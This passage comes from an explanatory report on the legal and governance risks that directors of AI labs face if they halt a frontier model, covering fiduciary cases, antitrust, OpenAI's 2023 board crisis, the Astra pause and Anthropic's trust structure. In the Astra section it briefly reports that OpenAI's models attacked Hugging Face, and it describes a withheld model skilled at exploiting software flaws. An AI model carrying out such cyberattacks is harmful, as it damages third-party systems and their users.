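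Will also noted that Disney had told shareholders it took part in politics. Anthropic has gone further by telling investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

*Simeone* is an imperfect precedent for a decision to halt. The plaintiff sought documents rather than damages, and there was no evidence that anyone had threatened the special district before Disney first spoke out, whereas a board that halts a model knows at the time that it is giving up revenue. But the plaintiff failed to meet even the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, and a shareholder seeking damages would have to prove far more.

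An older case more closely resembles a halt, because the board rejected a source of revenue that all its rivals used. By 1966 every major league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs, a Delaware company, played night games at home. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the club, would not install lights. He allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. A minority shareholder sued the directors over the lost ticket sales. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit without deciding whether Wrigley was right. The court suggested that harm to the neighborhood might eventually hurt the club too.

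The best-known decision against a board is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and cut car prices. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million but let its expansion go ahead. The directors paid no damages, and Ford, who owned most of the shares, received more than half the money.

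Black, Cheffins and Klausner found 13 cases in which outside directors paid personally, and none involved a board that gave up profit for safety.

Directors of Alphabet and Meta need a reason for a pause that is connected with shareholders' interests, as *eBay v. Newmark* shows, so the claim that fiduciary duty forbids a pause is partly right about them. But they can almost always give such a reason, and directors of OpenAI and Anthropic do not need one. Shareholders with enough votes may be able to replace a cautious board, but that is a separate risk from having to pay damages.

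### When a delay leads to a fraud suit

Investors have a better claim if the company promised them the product. In June 2024, Apple previewed features for its voice assistant, Siri, that would use personal information and interpret what was on the user's screen. It promoted them with the iPhone 16 that year and delayed them in March 2025. Apple was still working on them in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

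The delay led to two groups of lawsuits. Buyers of the phone sued over the advertising, saying they would have paid less or not bought it if they had known the truth. Courts combined these cases, and in September 2025 Apple asked the judge to dismiss them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025).

In *Tucker v. Apple*, investors sued Apple and some of its senior executives for securities fraud, according to the law firm BFA Law. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025) reports that a pension fund filed a similar complaint in July 2025, which also covered Apple's commissions on app sales. Apple replied that there was no proof it had known in June 2024 that the Siri features would take longer than expected, according to 9to5Mac. It moved to dismiss the investors' case on February 25,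 2026. By August, Kessler Topaz, a law firm for investors, reported that both sides had finished their written arguments. No ruling has been widely reported since.

Apple's defense would help an AI company too, because an honest forecast does not become fraud when the company misses the date. Suppose a chief executive announces that a model will launch in March. Investors may have a case if the safety team had already said that its tests would last until June, but probably not if the tests reveal an unexpected danger in February and the board halts the model.

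A company can reduce the risk by promising to launch in March only if the model passes its tests. Federal law also gives listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not for those made in an initial public offering.

A company usually does not have to announce a halt immediately. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. But executives who keep telling investors that a halted model is on schedule risk being sued.

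Fraud suits over a delayed release are mainly a risk to the people who promised the launch date. An executive who lied about the date has a personal reason to release the model on time, since a delay might expose the lie. An outside director who made no promise doesn't have that reason, and so is a better judge of whether to wait.

### What a halt would cost Anthropic

The commercial cost of a halt probably deters most boards more than the threat of a lawsuit. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a halt, but most of its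 revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so many could quickly switch to a better model.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power. The table shows its largest agreements, with figures from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Mostly not, even if it uses less |
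| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Mostly not, even if it uses less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly not, even if it uses less |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

Estimates of total commitments differ because some contracts are conditional or cancellable. Yeni Şafak puts the firm commitments at $417 billion or more. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts roughly $500 billion as non-cancellable, but that figure includes the SpaceXAI deal. The broadest total is about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

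Anthropic could afford a short halt. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised another $107.3 billion when it listed in November. It has already given up some revenue. The company told investors that it had chosen not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

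A long halt on all new models would be much more dangerous. Anthropic's commitments are about $71 billion for the year to September 2027 and about $452 billion in total by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO*. Commitments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If a halt cut revenue in half, and Anthropic raised no more money and changed none of its contracts, it would run out of cash in the fourth year, even if it paid its staff nothing.

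This example is only a rough illustration. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceXAI deal, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If its contracts allow, it might rent spare capacity to other companies, as SpaceXAI does now. But customers might leave faster than the example assumes.

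Anthropic has warned investors about some of these losses. NDTV Profit reported its warning about delayed or abandoned opportunities, and The New Republic quoted its warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The directors could legally accept the cost if they had asked for figures like these and thought the danger justified it, but it is much less certain that they would want to.

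### If a halt threatens insolvency

Under Delaware law, directors whose honest, informed decision to halt a model bankrupted the company would very probably not be personally liable for it. While a company is solvent, its creditors must rely on their contracts and cannot sue directors for breach of duty. Once it is insolvent, they can bring derivative suits, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gheewalla* (2007). But they sue on the company's behalf, so the business judgment rule and any exculpation clause still protect the directors.

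However, the directors might have to rely on Side A cover for their legal costs, and they can become personally liable for some of the company's debts. For example, directors who control a company's payments can owe the payroll taxes it withheld from staff if they willfully fail to pass the money to the government.

Insolvency also makes risky releases more attractive to shareholders. In an invented example, a company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $120 billion. If it halts its new model, those figures stay the same. If it releases the model, its assets have a 50% chance of rising to $200 billion and a 50% chance of falling to $20 billion in a disaster.

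| | Value after a halt | Average value after a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | $0 | $40 billion |
| Creditors | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $110 billion |

If the company is insolvent, its shareholders have nothing to lose, so they and any directors who own shares might favor release, while creditors would prefer a halt. In *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015), the Court of Chancery held that directors of an insolvent company may take a risk that they honestly believe will raise the value of the whole company, even if creditors would bear the loss. The court did not require directors to take such risks, so they could release the model or wait.

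British directors must consider creditors' interests once insolvency is probable. If they keep trading after they should have known that the company could not avoid insolvent liquidation, a court can order them to pay toward its debts.

### Halting together with rivals

A company loses fewer customers in a halt if its competitors stop too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

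Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so an agreement with rivals to slow down could violate it. A company that halts alone has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply, even if rivals notice the halt and independently decide to follow.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No ruling on this claim is widely known.

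The subscribers will need facts that point to an actual agreement. The US Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Public statements can help form an agreement, for example when one chief executive offers to stop if the others do and they accept. But competitors may jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would restrict competition, so calls for regulation are fairly safe.

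If the companies agreed to pause, safety would be a weak antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. Judges are more tolerant when competitors share test methods or set a common safety standard, and usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

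Dario Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, but Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman has a good argument about shared testing, but a waiver would matter much more for an agreement to delay models.

#### What individuals risk

Violating section 1 of the Sherman Act is also a crime, for which individuals face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for practices such as secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, and they have to prove intent. They seem unlikely to charge directors over a safety pause that the companies announced.

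Civil suits are the more realistic risk. People who paid too much because of an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss, and anyone who took part can be liable for the whole amount. If an agreed six-month pause kept prices $2 a month higher for 50 million subscribers, they would lose $600 million and could claim $1.8 billion. They would normally collect from the companies, but a director who helped arrange the pause could also be sued. The company could pay on behalf of a director who had acted in good faith.

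Directors would face far greater personal risk if they knew the agreement was illegal, because knowingly making an illegal agreement is bad faith even if the aim is to make people safer. If the company then had to pay subscribers $1.8 billion, a shareholder could sue to make the directors repay it, and neither exculpation nor indemnification would cover the judgment. This is one of the few ways a halt could cost directors their savings. Competent legal advice that the agreement was lawful would give them a strong defense.

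#### A waiver or guidance

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety agreements between developers but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would leave directors with some risk, because customers can still sue even if the Justice Department tells companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Congress could remove that risk by exempting safety agreements or by requiring every developer to pause.

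An American exemption would not bind other countries. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on a technology, rather than to fix prices. An agreement to pause AI development would also involve not competing on a technology, though for a better reason.

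## What boards at OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and who can replace them

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reversed the decision within days. The directors were not trying to halt a model, and the threat of lawsuits probably had little to do with the reversal. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a board cannot put safety ahead of investors.

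### The removal of Sam Altman

At the time, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, and Brockman chaired the board. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

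On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman then resigned. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

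Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

#### Legal threats

The directors did hear legal arguments. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them they were violating their responsibilities by endangering the company. Toner replied that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Reuters reported on the Monday that some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board.

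No investor is known to have sued, and any who did would have had a weak case. The investors had put money into a business that the nonprofit controlled, so they had no vote on the nonprofit's directors and no obvious right to enforce those directors' duties. OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The business was also a limited liability company, and Delaware law allows such a company's founding agreement to reduce or remove its managers' duties.

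#### Pressure from staff and investors

The employees' threat was much more urgent than a lawsuit, which would have taken months to reach a first ruling. Most of the staff could have left that week, leaving the directors in control of a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to run them.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff made the threat to leave believable.

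Better insurance or indemnification would not have solved this problem, because directors who were certain they would never have to pay damages would still have faced the loss of the company's workforce.

#### Why the episode says little about halting a model

OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, less than two weeks before the board dismissed Altman, and the board did not try to withdraw it. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board acted because trust between it and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman was running OpenAI again when it published the summary, and the full findings are not public.

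Toner gave a somewhat different account in 2024. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Safety may therefore have mattered indirectly, since a board cannot supervise a release if it cannot trust the chief executive's account of the safety tests.

It is hard to know how OpenAI's staff would have reacted if the directors had delayed one model and published the test result that worried them. Employees would probably have lost less money from a three-month delay than from Altman's departure, and the board could have explained its reason.

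### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can now require safety measures, including a halt to a release, without dismissing anyone, and it has used this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions. Nobody at the company had resisted, he said.

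Kolter gave this evidence under oath, but as chair he had a reason to show that the committee works. The public does not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Two three-day delays would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than two three-month delays.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee can ask for another test without declaring a model unsafe, and management can agree without admitting that it was about to make a mistake. The test also gives directors more information, which improves their legal position whatever they decide.

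#### Limits on its independence

The committee's authority rests partly on a contract and a written resolution of the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI has published neither. The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit then had no chief executive.

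OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September it had not named one. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to appear on its website.

The two boards have almost the same members, which may be one reason the committee met no resistance, since the company's directors are unlikely to fight a delay their colleagues have requested. But the Foundation's directors also help set the company's revenue targets and approve its spending, so they may hesitate to stop a launch that their own plans depend on. The mission-only clause is meant to prevent this, and the directors attend yearly training on handling their two sets of duties.

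### The Astra pause of August 2026

In August 2026, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next major model. It had made a preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. On August 18 the company said it would add safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. By August 28 it had restarted its largest training run.

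The public doesn't know who ordered the pause. Management probably did, since it makes such decisions under the framework, but the committee may have asked for it or only heard about it.

OpenAI had promised that before any model reached the Critical level, it would decide what safeguards such a model needed. It had not done so when Astra reached that level. Its staff had to choose measures such as isolated test environments and restricted network access while the company was waiting to resume work. A board could reasonably have asked for a list of safeguards a year earlier, when drawing it up would not have delayed anything.

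Astra was on sale by October. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop some work for a short time after a serious scare, when the public and two attorneys general are watching. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for a long time, or would stop because of a danger that only the company can see.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

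No board vote on Mythos is publicly known, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably made the decision, as they do for most models. Anthropic said the policy had not required it to hold the model back, so the decision was a matter of judgment, and directors who disagreed could have told management to release the model.

If a shareholder had sued over the lost sales, the board could have given the usual business reasons for caution and added that many of the likely victims of a cyberattack were Anthropic's own customers. The company also kept a relationship with the large firms that received access. Limiting the release of Mythos cost some revenue but didn't stop development, so it is much easier for a board to defend than a halt.

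### A weaker promise to pause

Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It had made that commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model in some circumstances, depending partly on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors. TIME quoted Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while rivals continued.

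The board shares responsibility for this change because the policy requires board approval for any amendment. This seems to be the clearest case of Anthropic's directors themselves making a decision about future halts, and they gave management more freedom to continue.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and there is no public evidence that liability influenced the decision. Fear of lawsuits might still have been one motive, since California's SB 53 had begun the month before to penalize companies for breaking their published safety frameworks.

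Dario Amodei made a broader promise when Anthropic listed its shares in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He also said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His promise contains no exception for competitors, but the written policy that the board approves does.

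### The government takes two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The order left the directors very little to decide. They could have challenged it in court, but knowingly keeping the models available while it was in force would have been bad faith under Delaware law. A shareholder would have had no real claim against them over the 19 days of lost sales, because they had to obey the order.

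Lawfare reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. OpenAI's directors could legally have refused. They could also have easily justified agreeing on business grounds, since the company needs good relations with its regulators and sells to the government.

Both cases show that a halt is much simpler for directors when someone outside the company wants it, because they do not have to convince investors that the danger is real or that waiting is worth the cost. But if an order covers only one company, its customers can still move to a rival.

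### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Directors who halt a model may fear losing their seats more than losing a lawsuit. At most listed companies, shareholders can vote them out. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do this without the support of the founders or the trust.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trust has had the right to elect four since February 2026, although one of those seats requires an additional approval.

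#### The trust

Anthropic created the trust because the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against its public purpose when decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would gain its majority on the board over time.

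The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Their only share in the company, the single Class T share, pays them nothing even if Anthropic makes a profit.

The trust can remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out, but its four directors could if they agreed. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can stop company decisions, as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says, but only in a narrow sense, such as when it must approve a Risk Report that relies on rivals' models being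 equally dangerous.

In practice the trust's majority has been weaker than four out of seven. In early October 2026 one of the trust's seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie, as the blogger loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If the trust's three directors had voted to halt a model and the other three to release it, Amodei would have decided.

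In October, the directors the trust had chosen were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of a drugmaker; and Chris Liddell. They have run very large organizations, but none is an AI safety researcher. thezvi argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That may be slightly unfair, because Narasimhan has made many decisions about whether a risky product is ready to sell. Still, these directors would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's own staff to explain a test result.

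The trust appointed both Narasimhan and Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Shareholders could not remove either of them for recommending a delay.

#### The founders

The founders control the other three seats. Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, together have the remaining 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' percentage. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, hold Class N shares that have no general vote.

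Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. The founders also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September, counting some options and stock awards, so their total voting power is higher than 50.1%.

Dario and Daniela Amodei are both founders and directors, so they need the support of at least two other founders to be sure of keeping their board seats. Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating committee, which receives notice of new trustees. Stock exchange rules normally allow only independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

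The founders' special share will end after most of the founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. To replace all the directors they elect, shareholders would have to win votes in more than one year.

These arrangements give Anthropic's directors unusual freedom to accept a loss. If the board delayed a model for six months and the share price fell by half, every outside investor could vote against the directors and all seven might still keep their seats. The arrangements also protect a hasty board, because shareholders who thought the company was taking reckless risks could not vote the directors out either.

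### Can investors still end the trust?

Anthropic's outside investors probably cannot end the trust on their own now that the company is listed, but the founders and employees together apparently can overrule it.

Anthropic's trust originally had what the company called failsafe provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the exact figures. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

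The charter in force before the listing gave the critics little support, because it allowed the trust's Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. Loops concluded that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which is private.

The listing changed whose support such a vote would need. If it is a general shareholder vote, investors cannot win even a simple majority against the founders, because the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could reach two-thirds with about a third of the Class A votes.

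Anthropic has also created Class E shares, which let employees vote on certain special matters. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Thezvi, who read the whole registration statement, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if these employees side with them. The exact majority needed to overrule it is not widely known.

A trust that founders and employees can overrule is well protected from a hedge fund that wants faster releases, but less so from the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei for releasing a model too early, his co-founders and the staff would be the ones who could undo that decision. Their pledges to charity should make them care somewhat less about the share price, though they may still want the stock they pledged to hold its value.

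### Do mission guardians defeat their own purpose?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, warn that bodies such as the trust may do too much. Critics usually say such bodies will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter call the members of these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians". The guardians decide how much of investors' profit to give up, but investors cannot replace them and nobody can pay them to pursue something as vague as humanity's benefit. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

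#### The Ben & Jerry's example

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and kept control of finance and operations, but let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years.

In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli partner's license. Customers boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors' attempt to end the Israeli partner's sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give the partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream.

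Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board tried to remove Altman and almost destroyed the company, and its members then lost their seats. Many of the researchers who cared most about safety later left, and some founded competitors. Fried told Fortune (2026) that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety".

They regard Anthropic's failsafe as a sensible "kill switch" for investors, but accept that it makes the trust less able to protect the public. Their paper came out in May, before the listing gave the founders their majority.

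#### The reply

Two companies are very little evidence, and Fried and Reiter admit that guardians might work well elsewhere. Ben & Jerry's guardians did work for two decades. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

OpenAI is a weaker example than Ben & Jerry's. If WilmerHale's summary is right, the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, so the episode does not show what happens when guardians give up profit for safety. It is also hard to know how many researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing. Several who left in 2024 complained that the company was giving safety too little attention, and it might have started doing so sooner if there had been no conflict.

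The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene in the decisions of OpenAI's guardians, as they did over the 2025 restructuring. But the attorneys general act slowly and rarely, so Fried and Reiter are right that the guardians answer to nobody for most of their month-to-month decisions.

The Safety and Security Committee's record is probably the best reply to Fried and Reiter. The committee's members are the same kind of guardian, since OpenAI's investors cannot remove them. They asked for two delays and apparently got both, and nobody resigned or sued. The committee had a defined power over releases and used it on particular models, whereas the 2023 board had to choose between accepting Altman's conduct and dismissing him. Guardians with smaller and more specific powers may be less likely to cause the disaster that Fried and Reiter describe.

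This reply is also incomplete, because nobody knows how much those two delays cost. If they cost almost nothing, they do not show what would happen when guardians and investors seriously disagree.

Fried and Reiter's stronger argument is that if only one or two companies have guardians, "unguarded" competitors will take the opportunities that the guarded ones give up. The same is true of any company that halts alone, whatever its structure. This is a reason for a law covering every developer, but it does not show that a particular company is safer without guardians.

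### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

None of the boards of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX is publicly known to have voted to halt a frontier model on safety grounds. Boards do not publish their minutes, so a director may have stopped one in private.

Managers at these companies have delayed or restricted AI products. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, and took months to restore the feature. Later that year Microsoft postponed Recall, which regularly captures the user's screen, after security researchers criticized it. In 2025 Meta delayed a very large model called Behemoth, reportedly because it was not good enough. Early in 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tools after people used them to make sexual pictures of real women and several governments intervened. Most of these decisions followed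 public embarrassment or disappointing technical results, and none is known to have needed a board vote.

The table shows who could replace a board that ordered a halt.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Could outside investors alone replace the board? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four; the founders' vote decides the other three | No |
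| Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of the votes | No |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes | No |
| SpaceX | Shareholders; Elon Musk has a majority of the votes | No |
| Microsoft | Shareholders; nobody has a majority | Yes |

A board that wanted to stop a model at Meta or SpaceX would mainly need to persuade one man, who could replace the directors if he disagreed. The law would protect those directors from damages nearly as well as it protects directors at OpenAI, but it would not stop him from removing them. A cautious board at Microsoft would have to convince large investment funds, many of which also own shares in Microsoft's competitors and might lose less from a delay than Microsoft would.

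## What studies show about liability and corporate risk-taking

Economists and legal scholars have tested whether companies behave differently when their leaders are harder for shareholders to sue. Most of this research covers ordinary listed companies, which have enough product recalls, worker injuries and patent filings to compare statistically. It gives some evidence that the threat of a suit makes managers more careful. But much of it relies on one group of state laws that may have barely reduced the number of suits.

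### Laws that made derivative suits harder

If at least half the directors are biased, Delaware lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit without first asking the board to sue. Twenty-three other states removed this option between 1989 and 2005 by passing universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask first in every case. Directors rarely agree to a suit against themselves, and judges usually accept their refusal. Georgia and Michigan passed the first of these laws, and Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, passed one in 1997.

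Because the states passed these laws at different times, researchers can compare companies that came under a new law with companies that did not. In a hypothetical example, two software companies have headquarters in Ohio, but one is incorporated in a state that passes such a law and the other in Delaware. If research spending rises from 8% to 10% of assets at the first and from 8% to 9% at the second, researchers attribute the extra percentage point to the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both companies would have followed the same trend without the law.

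#### More research, and riskier research

Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, applied this method to 4,526 listed American companies from 1976 to 2006. After a universal demand law took effect, the companies it covered raised their research and development spending by about 1% of assets compared with other companies, an increase of about an eighth over the average of 7.9%.

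The companies did not file significantly more patents overall, but they filed 10% to 12% more that drew mostly on technology new to them, and about 7% more in fields where they had no patents before. The number of patents among the most cited in their field rose by 3% to 4%. Research spending rose by 2.2% of assets in industries with volatile share prices, where shareholders sue more often, but did not change significantly in less volatile industries.

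The proposed explanation is that experiments often fail, a failure lowers the share price, and a lower share price attracts lawsuits. Lin and colleagues give the example of Tesla, whose leaders faced a derivative suit after the batteries in several of its cars caught fire in 2013. Managers who fear such suits may choose to make small improvements to products they already understand.

The effect should be large at a frontier AI company because it spends heavily on research in a volatile industry. But the study does not measure how dangerous the new products were. A company that explores more might find a better way to control its models or build a model that is much better at hacking.

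#### Fewer recalls

Recalling a product is closer to withdrawing a model. In *The Boeing Lesson*, Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 30 years of data and found that companies incorporated in states with universal demand laws were almost 30% less likely to announce a recall. For example, a 10% chance of a recall in a given year would fall to about 7%. These companies also took longer to announce the recalls they did make, according to *Sue me if you can*, an article by the same researchers in The Conversation.

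The researchers controlled for improvements in quality and concluded that safer products did not explain the fall in recalls. This is the hardest part of the study to get right, because nobody can count the defects that companies kept quiet about.

The laws had a weaker effect on companies that large institutional investors watched closely and on companies that paid more attention to their customers. Hoffmann and colleagues want states to let shareholders sue over consumer safety without first making a request to the board.

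#### More injuries at work

*Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*, a University of Alabama dissertation, links universal demand laws to worse workplace safety. The effect was stronger in companies with weak governance and in industries with little competition or few union members. *Shareholder litigation and workplace safety* (Gong, Guo and Wang, 2023) uses the same laws to study the same question. Any weakness in using those laws as a test would affect both works, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

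### Did the laws reduce lawsuits?

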